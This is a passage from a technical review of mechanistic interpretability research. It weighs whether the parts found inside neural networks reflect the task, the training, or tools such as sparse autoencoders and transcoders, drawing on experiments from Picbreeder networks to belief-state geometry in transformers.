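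In both experiments the task had separable parts, but modules appeared only under some kinds of selection. The 2013 result from Clune and colleagues is better evidence for the training view because they changed only the penalty on connections, whereas Kashtan and Alon changed the sequence of goals, which one could count as changing the task. Gao and colleagues apply a similar pressure when they train weight-sparse language models. A penalty on connections favours sparse networks on any task, so sparsity alone would be little evidence about the structure of the retina problem, but the network's split into left and right matches how that problem divides.

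### Two networks that draw the same skull

The best-known evidence for the training view is a pair of networks that produce almost exactly the same image of a skull. Kumar, Clune and colleagues took one from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, and trained the other by gradient descent (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025).

Both networks take the position of one pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and return the pixel's colour. Running a network on every position produces the whole picture. The same method can display any hidden unit, by colouring each position according to how active the unit is there. Because the network's only inputs are positions, this picture shows everything the unit does on the grid. A language model's units can't be displayed this completely because the model has far too many possible inputs.

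Picbreeder showed each visitor 15 pictures at a time. The visitor chose favourites, and the software altered or combined the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Networks started small and occasionally gained units and connections. Visitors had no set target and could follow whatever looked interesting.

To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered network that computed the same function. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel. The layered network could therefore represent the evolved solution, but gradient descent found a different one.

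In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most hidden units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* and *entangled*. A fractured representation splits one concept into separate pieces, as when a network draws the two sides of a symmetric face by unrelated means. Entanglement means that features that should vary independently affect each other. For example, in a network trained to draw an apple, changing a weight that controlled the apple's size also changed its stem.

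In the second test, a weight sweep, the researchers gradually varied one weight, kept the rest fixed and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, sweeping some single weights opened the mouth or closed one eye, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, sweeps broke the symmetry and distorted the picture.

The trained network is unlikely to contain the same tidy parts as the evolved one in a simply rotated form. Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and found only slightly more order. They also swept weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on any choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, while the trained one still became distorted. These results do not rule out every other way of dividing up the network.

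They explain this by the order in which features were discovered. Symmetry appeared in the evolved skull's ancestors long before anything resembled a skull, so later features could build on it. Gradient descent moved directly towards the finished picture. The explanation resembles the staircase argument, in which a network learns reusable parts because simpler steps come first. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley supports it. When they used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce its pictures as fixed targets, without humans making the selections, the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

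Kumar and colleagues propose the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* based on these cases, which is that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly in large models too. The step from skulls to large models is the weakest part of the argument. Each drawing network learns a single picture, so it never has to draw a second face, where having learned symmetry would help. A network trained on thousands of faces might well learn one mechanism for both sides. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and leave it for future work.

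The visitors' choices also complicate the comparison. Visitors could continue a lineage only if altering its networks produced pictures they liked, so they may have been selecting for networks that change gracefully, which the weight sweep also measures. Their choices supplied information about what people find meaningful, while gradient descent had only the pixels of one picture. The comparison therefore changes the search method, the network's history and the available information at once.

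Kumar and colleagues compare networks in detail for only three of Picbreeder's thousands of images (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and orderliness is judged by eye. They chose which sweeps to print, although they published the complete set and say that the printed ones are broadly representative. An earlier study by Huizinga and colleagues found similar organisation in many Picbreeder networks. The three comparisons show that networks with very different internal organisation can produce the same picture, but not how often ordinary training produces the fractured kind.

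### Training for regular units

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) removed the human visitors from the comparison. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this paper and the skull study. The paper's method adds a second network, a *unified factored organizer* (UFO), which learns to compress the main network's activations.

1. The researchers record a hidden unit's activations over many inputs and rescale them to a fixed mean and variance, so that the main network can't make them easier to compress just by shrinking them.
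2. The UFO squeezes this record through a narrow layer, in some experiments only two numbers wide, and tries to reconstruct it.
3. The main network trains on its task loss plus λ times the reconstruction error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. The UFO updates only on the activations that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular ones and stop penalising them.

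Another version compresses a whole layer's activations on one input instead of one unit's activations on many inputs.

Sheppard and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, with and without a UFO. Without a UFO, the hidden units were irregular and did not reflect the butterfly's symmetry. In the successful runs with a UFO, many more units were symmetric or showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. Here the extra order came from a change in the training, not the task, and no person had to guide the search.

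The result was not reliable across random starts, and the UFO networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Regular units are also not always distinct parts, and one of the displayed networks had many near-duplicate units. The butterfly is symmetric, so the penalty may have helped the network use order already in the picture. Training on an irregular picture would test whether the penalty can create order that the task lacks, but Sheppard and colleagues do not report such a test.

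They also looked for a benefit that doesn't depend on judging pictures, using division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems. On tasks like this, a network may fit its training examples early and solve new ones only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. The usual way to shorten the delay is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. All the runs below used the same weight decay, with eight random starts for each method.

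| Added to weight decay | Median steps to 99% accuracy on new problems | Runs that succeeded within 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| UFO on single attention links | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, updated on all activations | 38,000 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, with frozen random weights | No median | 1 of 8 |
| UFO on a whole layer's attention | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, with frozen random weights | 33,000 | 8 of 8 |

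An attention link carries information between two positions in a transformer's input. The best UFO shortened the delay about 12-fold, and it worked far better when it learned selectively. But in the whole-layer version, even a frozen random UFO gave a threefold speed-up, so part of the gain there came from the narrow layer rather than from what the UFO had learned. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the UFO settings by trial and error and counted training steps, which leaves out the extra computation each step needs.

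The speed-up shows that pressure towards regular activations can help a network generalise, but not that the resulting parts are easier to name. The networks with and without a UFO could learn the same circuit for division, one sooner than the other.

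## The view that it comes from the measuring tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a sparse description of whatever activations it receives, because its training penalises anything else. In one common type, TopK, the designer sets the maximum number of active features, k. The encoder scores every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 32, at most 32 features are active per input, whether the activations come from a trained network, a random network or pure noise. The sparsity of an SAE's description is therefore no evidence about the network.

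An SAE can still fail, either because its few active entries reconstruct the activations badly or because nobody can say what the entries respond to. But success on both counts might have little to do with what the network computes. Text has sparse causes that people can name, since any given word, topic or language is absent from most passages. If a network merely keeps different words apart, its activations will form separate clusters for them, and an SAE can find these clusters regardless of how the network later uses them.

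### A list of animals

Suppose a network draws an animal when given its name. Its early layers turn the name into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw the animal using only those numbers. Nothing in the later layers corresponds to a giraffe. A person could set the fifty numbers by hand to get a unicorn, even if the training data had no unicorns.

An SAE trained on the later layers may still find one entry per animal. If we consider just two of the numbers, and an elephant has size 4 and tail length 3 in arbitrary units, its coefficients along the size and tail axes add up to 7. A dictionary vector that points straight at the elephant needs only one coefficient, √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the dictionary has room for every animal, the sparsity penalty therefore favours a list of animals over the two variables that the network uses to draw. The same penalty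 gave the right answer in the cat-and-car example, where the two signals seldom occurred together, but it gives the wrong one here because every animal has both a size and a tail length. The entries would be interpretable, since the label "elephant" correctly predicts when the elephant entry is active, but they would not accurately describe how the network draws.

The drawing network does the same job on every input, while a language model deals with Latin grammar, computer code and political opinion, but rarely all three at once. This difference helps SAEs. Even if the variables for each job are all active together, most of the model's variables are idle on any given text. A dictionary of limited size also has less room to list every case within each job. An SAE's sparse description could therefore match the model's own variables. Removing everything the network has learned is one way to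 find out how much it contributes.

### Random networks

Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the same model at the start of training, before it had learned anything
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
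- a model randomised in the same way except for the embeddings of its tokens (words or fragments of words)
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation

A language model described each feature based on the texts that activated it most. The model then read texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The feature's score measures how reliably the model ranked correctly marked texts above incorrectly marked ones, with 0.5 as chance.

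In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models.

The control limits how much the tool can explain. Its SAEs, like the others, allowed at most 32 active features per token, but the features were not legible, so an SAE cannot turn noise into features that people can name. Unlike the control, the random networks had a consistent vector for each token.

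Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that random networks preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few dictionary directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE could still find it. The second explanation is that random networks add sparsity. In the researchers' tests, SAEs could describe artificial sparse data much more sparsely than dense random noise. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was much smaller, and the output was fairly sparse even when the input was noise.

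Heap and colleagues leave open whether preservation or amplification matters more in transformers. Preservation would mean that the structure comes from the text, while amplification would mean that it comes from the architecture. Amplification is unlikely to explain the scores unless the text also contributes, since the control had sparse codes but no legible features.

The main reply is that trained networks have different features from random ones, even when the average scores are similar. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, which suggests more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, and features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. For example, one feature in a random model responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and sports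 shoes. Random models' features tended to have worse descriptions the more tokens they responded to, but trained models also had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

Other experiments do separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. They suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. In text, rare words often carry a specific meaning, so a feature that tracks one word gets a good description even if the network has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits the wider gap in small Pythia models. A legible feature is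 therefore weak evidence of learned structure if it tracks a single word, and better evidence if it tracks something that many words can express.

### Partly random tools

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises parts of the SAE instead of the network. It begins with artificial data, where the right answer is known. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

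When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about two thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true directions. The test was demanding because it had a fifth as many active directions as dimensions. In the main tests on a real model, the SAEs used about 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions.

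Those tests compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random kinds:

- In a *frozen decoder* SAE, the dictionary vectors stay random, but the encoder learns when to activate each one.
- In a *frozen encoder* SAE, the encoder weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and dictionary vectors learn.
- In a *soft-frozen decoder* SAE, each dictionary vector can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

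The researchers scored the SAEs on automated interpretability, probing and editing. Probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a known concept, such as the language of a text. Editing tests whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The best partly random SAE on each test scored 0.87 against the fully trained SAE's 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

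No single partly random SAE did this well on everything. These are the results for one SAE type on the language model Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and several layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

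The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A dictionary vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 allows substantial learning. Still, raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces the learned component to at most 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

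The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, and the encoder is free to learn this in both kinds of SAE with a frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. All these SAEs also ran on trained networks, so even random dictionary vectors could pick up what the network had learned. The results are good evidence that the usual benchmarks can't validate an SAE's particular list of features, but little evidence that the network has no learned structure.

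### One network, many dictionaries

If an SAE's features were the network's own parts, repeated analyses of the same network should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder vectors and between the two dictionary vectors.

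Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a good description of a feature doesn't show that another training run would find it. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even though TopK did best on the artificial data.

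The features also depend on choices that the researcher makes:

- **Dictionary size.** A larger SAE may replace one feature with several more specific ones. As Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, recount, Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not *canonical*, meaning that they are not the one correct set of units for analysing a network.
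- **Type of SAE.** Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that each type builds in an assumption about how a network arranges concepts. Ordinary ReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the others. TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of dimensions. But some language models seem to represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. As in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, a method finds the right parts only if its assumptions fit the data.
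- **Amount of data.** Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE type on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million.

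The features that fail to reappear may not matter much. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and two features needed only similar dictionary vectors to count as a match. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features referred more often to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

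The unstable features also lay in similar regions of activation space from run to run. A simple classifier trained to recognise them in one SAE did about as well on another. We would expect this if the network determines a region but no particular axes within it, as with independent Gaussian variables of equal variance. Each SAE would then find the same region but divide it up differently.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect. Li removed a feature from an image model's activations, separately removed the matching feature found by an SAE with a different random start, and compared the changes in the model's output. In three settings, the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change for 12 to 70% of pairs. When the second SAE had random dictionary vectors, the figure was 0%. This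 is expected, because a random vector is unlikely to resemble a learned one, but the test does separate learned dictionaries from random ones, which the usual benchmarks do poorly.

### Circuits that the network does not contain

Tools can also mislead us about how a network computes. Pruning can find small circuits even for nonsense tasks, and tools that replace part of a network may reach the same output by different steps. One such tool is a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that reads the input to one of a transformer's MLP blocks and predicts the block's output using sparse features.

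Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. The original block computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On varied data, a transcoder learns these two features for each number. Olah then repeated one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the data. The true mechanism needs three active features for this input. The transcoder learned a new feature that recognised the whole input and produced the whole output, so only one feature had to be active. The original block treats this input like any other. Such features appeared only when the data contained a repeated input and the training penalised active features.

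Penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the original block's may fix this. In the original block, a small change to the first number affects only the first output, but in a transcoder with the memorised feature it affects all three. When Olah added the penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly mixed. Olah describes the work as preliminary.

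In a *cross-layer transcoder*, features in one layer can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers. *Circuit Tracing* uses one to replace a language model's MLPs and draws a graph of which features influence which. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that these graphs can leave out intermediate steps. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), one of the goals in Kashtan and Alon's evolution experiment. Its first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The transcoder reproduced the network's outputs without activating any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of the four inputs and produced the final output directly.

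The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because activating a second-layer feature increases the penalty, while a first-layer feature that is already active can contribute to the second layer while adding little to it. Separate transcoders for each layer can't take this shortcut, and they found the true two-step circuit.

Nobody knows the true circuit in a real language model, so disagreements there are harder to settle. When Gemma-2-2B continued the text of a standard software licence, it appeared through the cross-layer transcoder to have simply memorised the passage, but through the single-layer transcoders it appeared to use general grammar for lists of verbs, with a small memorised correction.

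Graphs built from ordinary SAEs have a related problem, because they usually treat the next layer's selection of features as fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set one feature to zero and found that the next layer's TopK SAE selected different features in 74 to 89% of cases across five pairs of SAEs. Most of the change in the coefficients came from features that entered or left the selection. A corrected graph, which repeats the selection, reduced the median error in predicting the next layer's coefficients from 0.74 to 0.12 on one pair. But on a test of subject-verb agreement, it predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the usual graph. The features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change in the activations than the model had made, so part of the corrected graph's prediction came from the SAE's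 cutoff.

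## Does structure inside the network follow the data when the data changes?

If the structure in a network comes from the task, it should change when only the data changes. The clearest tests use artificial data, because researchers who choose the hidden variables know which parts to look for.

### Rare features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022 with their toy models of superposition. Each model compresses a list of features x into a smaller layer h, then tries to recover the list:

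h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The researchers set how often each feature is present. A present feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, and an absent one is zero.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The layer can store the first feature and drop the second, or it can store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU then recovers x₁ from positive values of h and x₂ from negative ones. This works perfectly unless both features are present, in which case they partly cancel. If the features matter equally and each is present with probability p, the average squared errors are

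- p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature and guessing the average of the other
- p²/3 for storing both

Storing both features gives a higher error than dropping one when both are always present (0.333 against 0.083), but a lower error when each is present a tenth of the time (0.003 against 0.031). The better choice switches when each feature is present with probability 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches in trained models. The architecture also matters, because without the ReLU, sharing dimensions never reduces the error, however rare the features are.

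These features occurred independently of one another, unlike words in real text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) trained the same kind of model to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so each is evidence for the other, and an overlap between their directions helps the model. The directions for related words formed clusters, and those for the months formed a circle.

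Training affected this result as well. The clusters were distinct when the layer had 200 dimensions, less distinct when it had 800, and distinct again when the researchers added weight decay. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights. If every word has its own direction and the ReLU filters out the interference, the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. If the layer keeps only the main patterns of co-occurrence, the squared weights add up to roughly the number of dimensions, which is much smaller, so weight decay favours the second solution.

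Correlations in the data also make the arrangement of features more repeatable across training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten runs by checking whether the same pairs of features ended up close together. The agreement between runs, measured as a correlation, was about 0.17 with uncorrelated features and between 0.80 and 0.92 with correlations across all the features. When the features are uncorrelated, the random initialization largely determines which ones end up close together.

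### Sparse activity with nothing to learn

Activation sparsity depends much less on the data. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) measured it in the MLP blocks of transformers with ReLU units. At the start of training, about half the units in the language model T5 were active on any given input, as expected from random weights. By the end, only 2.7% were. Most of the others still became active on some other inputs. In the layer they examined most closely, every unit was active on some inputs, but about 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time.

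One might suppose that this reflects the data, since any one photograph or sentence contains few of the things that a network can recognise. To test this, Li and colleagues trained an image transformer on altered versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

- **Random labels.** With every label replaced by a random one, fewer than 10% of the units were active in every layer. The early layers were sparser than with the true labels and the later ones denser.
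- **Random images.** With every photograph replaced by random pixels, the figure again stayed below 10% in every layer.
- **Unlimited random data.** The network received random pixels with random labels and never saw the same pair twice, so it could not even memorise them. In the middle layers, 10 to 20% of the units were active.

The data therefore affected how sparse the network became, but even when there was nothing to learn, far fewer units were active than at the start of training.

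Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the training dynamics, and they prove a result about the first training step. Suppose that the network's output is f = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the activation of a unit in the last hidden layer and vᵢ is its vector of output weights. If y is the target and the loss is half the squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to aᵢ is

vᵢ · (f − y) = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + vᵢ · (the other units' contributions − y)

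At the start, the output weight vᵢ is random and independent of the other units and the target, so the second term averages to zero. The first term is positive whenever the unit is active. Gradient descent therefore lowers the activations of active units on average, whatever the labels are. In effect, each unit initially adds noise to the output, so turning it down reduces the error. The proof covers only the first update, because after that the output weights depend on the labels.

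A later explanation covers deep networks and long training. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, start from the observation that ordinary training tends to find flat minima, settings of the weights around which the loss changes little. A small change to the weights that feed an inactive ReLU unit has no effect on the output, so a network with few active units has fewer ways for its loss to change. For ReLU blocks, they derive an equation of the form

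share of active units = sharpness ÷ (squared size of the block's inputs × squared gradient at its units)

where sharpness is a weighted sum of measures of how steeply the loss curves. In their experiments, the denominator grew faster than the sharpness during training, so the share of active units fell. This growth is something they observed and did not prove, so the equation moves part of the question elsewhere. But changes to the network that they designed to lower the ratio did make it sparser, by at least 36% in relative terms when they ran the trained networks.

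The exceptions mostly concern architecture. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compared ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation function, in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It found that 94.8% of activations were zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. Many current language models use SiLU or a similar function. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), these models are still sparse in the looser sense that many of their activations are small enough to ignore. *Sparsing Law* (2024) found that more training data made ReLU models sparser and SiLU models less sparse. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found no such sparsity in five-layer convolutional networks or in ResNet18 image classifiers.

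A low share of active units is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned sparse structure from its task. These experiments measured only how many units were active, not what they respond to, so the units could still be related to the data. Random pixels contain no objects, so a network trained on them is unlikely to have sparse units that respond to anything people could name.

### Five hidden processes in one stream

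To test whether a network's parts match the parts of its data, researchers need data with known parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built such data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't know the state, but can keep a probability for each one. This list of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*. When the symbol x appears, Bayes' rule updates the belief b to

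b′ = bT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (the sum of the entries of bT⁽ˣ⁾)

where row i, column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. With three states, the probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers are enough to specify the belief, which is a point in a triangle. Earlier work from 2024 by Shai and others found that small transformers trained on such symbols hold a copy of these points in their activations, which a linear map can read out.

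Now suppose that several processes run side by side. An observer could keep one probability for every combination of their states (a *joint* representation) or a separate belief about each process (a *factored* one). For example, if one two-state process has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and another has 0.6 and 0.4, the four combinations have probabilities of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. The joint belief needs three numbers and the factored one needs two, and multiplication recovers the first from the second. For N three-state processes, the joint form needs 3^N − 1 dimensions and the factored form 2N:

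| Number of processes | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,400 | 40 |

The factored form loses no information if the processes are *conditionally independent*, meaning that each observed symbol updates the belief about each process without introducing dependence between them.

Shai and colleagues combined five processes. At each step, three of them each emitted one of three symbols and the other two each emitted one of four, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination became a single token with an arbitrary number, so nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. (Two of the processes were a generalised kind without ordinary hidden states, but beliefs about them also vary in two dimensions.) A small transformer then learned to predict the next token.

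Accounting for 95% of the variance in the network's activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. At the same threshold, the factored form needs 10 dimensions. The joint form needs 135, fewer than 242 because the joint beliefs vary much more in some directions than in others. The subspaces for the five processes were also close to perpendicular. Their dimensions added up to 14 when measured separately, and together they spanned 12 dimensions. The split was already present in the vectors the network assigns to single tokens, before any attention or MLP block.

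The network in the main experiment was only 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the joint form even at the 95% threshold. That result alone can't show that a network would factor the processes if the joint form also fit. But networks 480 dimensions wide, which had plenty of room for the joint form, factored the processes too. So did networks trained on a chain of processes in which each one depended on those before it. Such a chain still meets the condition.

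### When the data no longer factor

Shai and colleagues then violated the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. Suppose a token suggests state A for the first process and state B for the second. Both clues are good if the token is genuine and worthless if it is noise, so later evidence that the first clue was right makes the second more credible. Separate beliefs about the two processes can't represent this link, so the factored form predicts less accurately than the joint one.

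At every noise level, the networks still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred updates. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded into further dimensions and their predictions improved.

The task view and the training view each explain part of this result. The five processes account for the number 10, and the later expansion was a response to links that the noise had created. But the data do not explain why the networks used the factored form first, when another form would have predicted better. Shai and colleagues attribute this to an *inductive bias*, a tendency of the architecture and training to favour some solutions over others. This tendency is not unique to transformers, since older recurrent networks also showed it, though less clearly when they were wide.

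The bias may be a general tendency to learn the simplest useful things first, rather than a specific preference for separate parts. There is evidence that language models learn simple statistics, such as which pairs of words occur together, before more complicated ones. Separate beliefs presumably capture most of what can be predicted in these data, so this general tendency could produce the same collapse. Every data set in the study contained five processes underneath the noise, so the experiments don't show whether a network would impose parts on data that had none.

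The subspaces are decomposable, because the belief about each process has its own directions and can change without affecting the others. They are also dense. Each belief always lies somewhere in its own two-dimensional region, so all ten coordinates are usually nonzero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is poorly suited to such subspaces because it might split each region into many small pieces and give each piece its own dictionary entry, just as it would list individual animals instead of representing their size and tail length. Shai and colleagues suggest that dense subspaces may be why some SAE features are active on a large share of inputs. They also see their results as grounds for representational optimism, which Kumar and colleagues questioned with the two skull networks.

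### Agents that influence each other

The parts of real systems usually affect one another. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that exchange messages. It proves that an observer who sees all the messages and starts with separate beliefs about each agent can keep those beliefs separate without losing anything. It also proves that any pair of interacting sequences can be described as two agents in a loop. Like the theorem on compositional sparsity, this second result is too general to explain why some networks have simple parts, because the agents in such a description may be very large.

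In one experiment, N agents passed messages around a circle, as in the game of telephone. An observer needs 8 dimensions to track each agent, because each has three hidden states and three possible messages (3 × 3 − 1 = 8). The factored form therefore needs 8N dimensions, or 40 for five agents, while the joint form needs 9^N − 1, or 59,048. At the 95% threshold, the joint form needs only 124 dimensions for five agents, but that is still about 11 times as many as the trained transformers used. With three or more agents, the transformers were within one dimension of the factored prediction at that threshold.

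Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether they could alter the parts separately. In a system of two agents, they replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs, although steering worked less well for some other processes.

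Their last experiment kept the agents' behavior the same but hid one agent's messages from the network. They calculated that an observer needs 8 dimensions when it sees everything and about 22 when it sees only half the exchange, because its beliefs about the two agents become linked. The trained networks needed 16 dimensions on average with full data and 27 with half of it, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. The generative structure alone therefore did not determine whether the network kept its parts separate. The choice of which variables to record also mattered, as Lin and colleagues had warned for physical systems.

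### A ring planted in ordinary text

The networks described so far all learned from meaningless symbols. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead hid a variable in text that reads more or less normally. As a language model wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens on average, each time to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. Jerpelea also trained a control network on text made with the same eight directions, except that the active direction could change to any of the other seven.

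Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight states to see how the networks arranged them. The averages used only the text before the first change, so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create a ring by themselves. Eight states can be arranged around a ring in 2,520 ways. The true order fitted the averages better than any other in the network trained on the ring, but ranked near the middle in the control. The architecture and training were the same, so the order must have come from the data. But the ring explained only 38% of the variation among the averages and was not visible in the two directions in which they varied most, so someone who did not already know the order might have missed it.

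In large models, the prompt alone can produce this kind of structure. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave six pretrained language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, without changing the language models' weights. After thousands of symbols, a linear map could read the correct belief state from the activations, explaining 83 to 99% of the variation at the best layer. Replacing the belief in the activations with an unrelated one made the language models' predictions much worse, so they were using the original belief.

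There is less evidence of belief states about the hidden variables of natural language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for them, and only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

### Why months form a circle

The shapes that researchers do find in language models include the circle of months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this circle from counts of which words appear near each other. Their theory concerns word embeddings, which learn one vector per word from these counts. For words i and j, the inner product of the two vectors approximates

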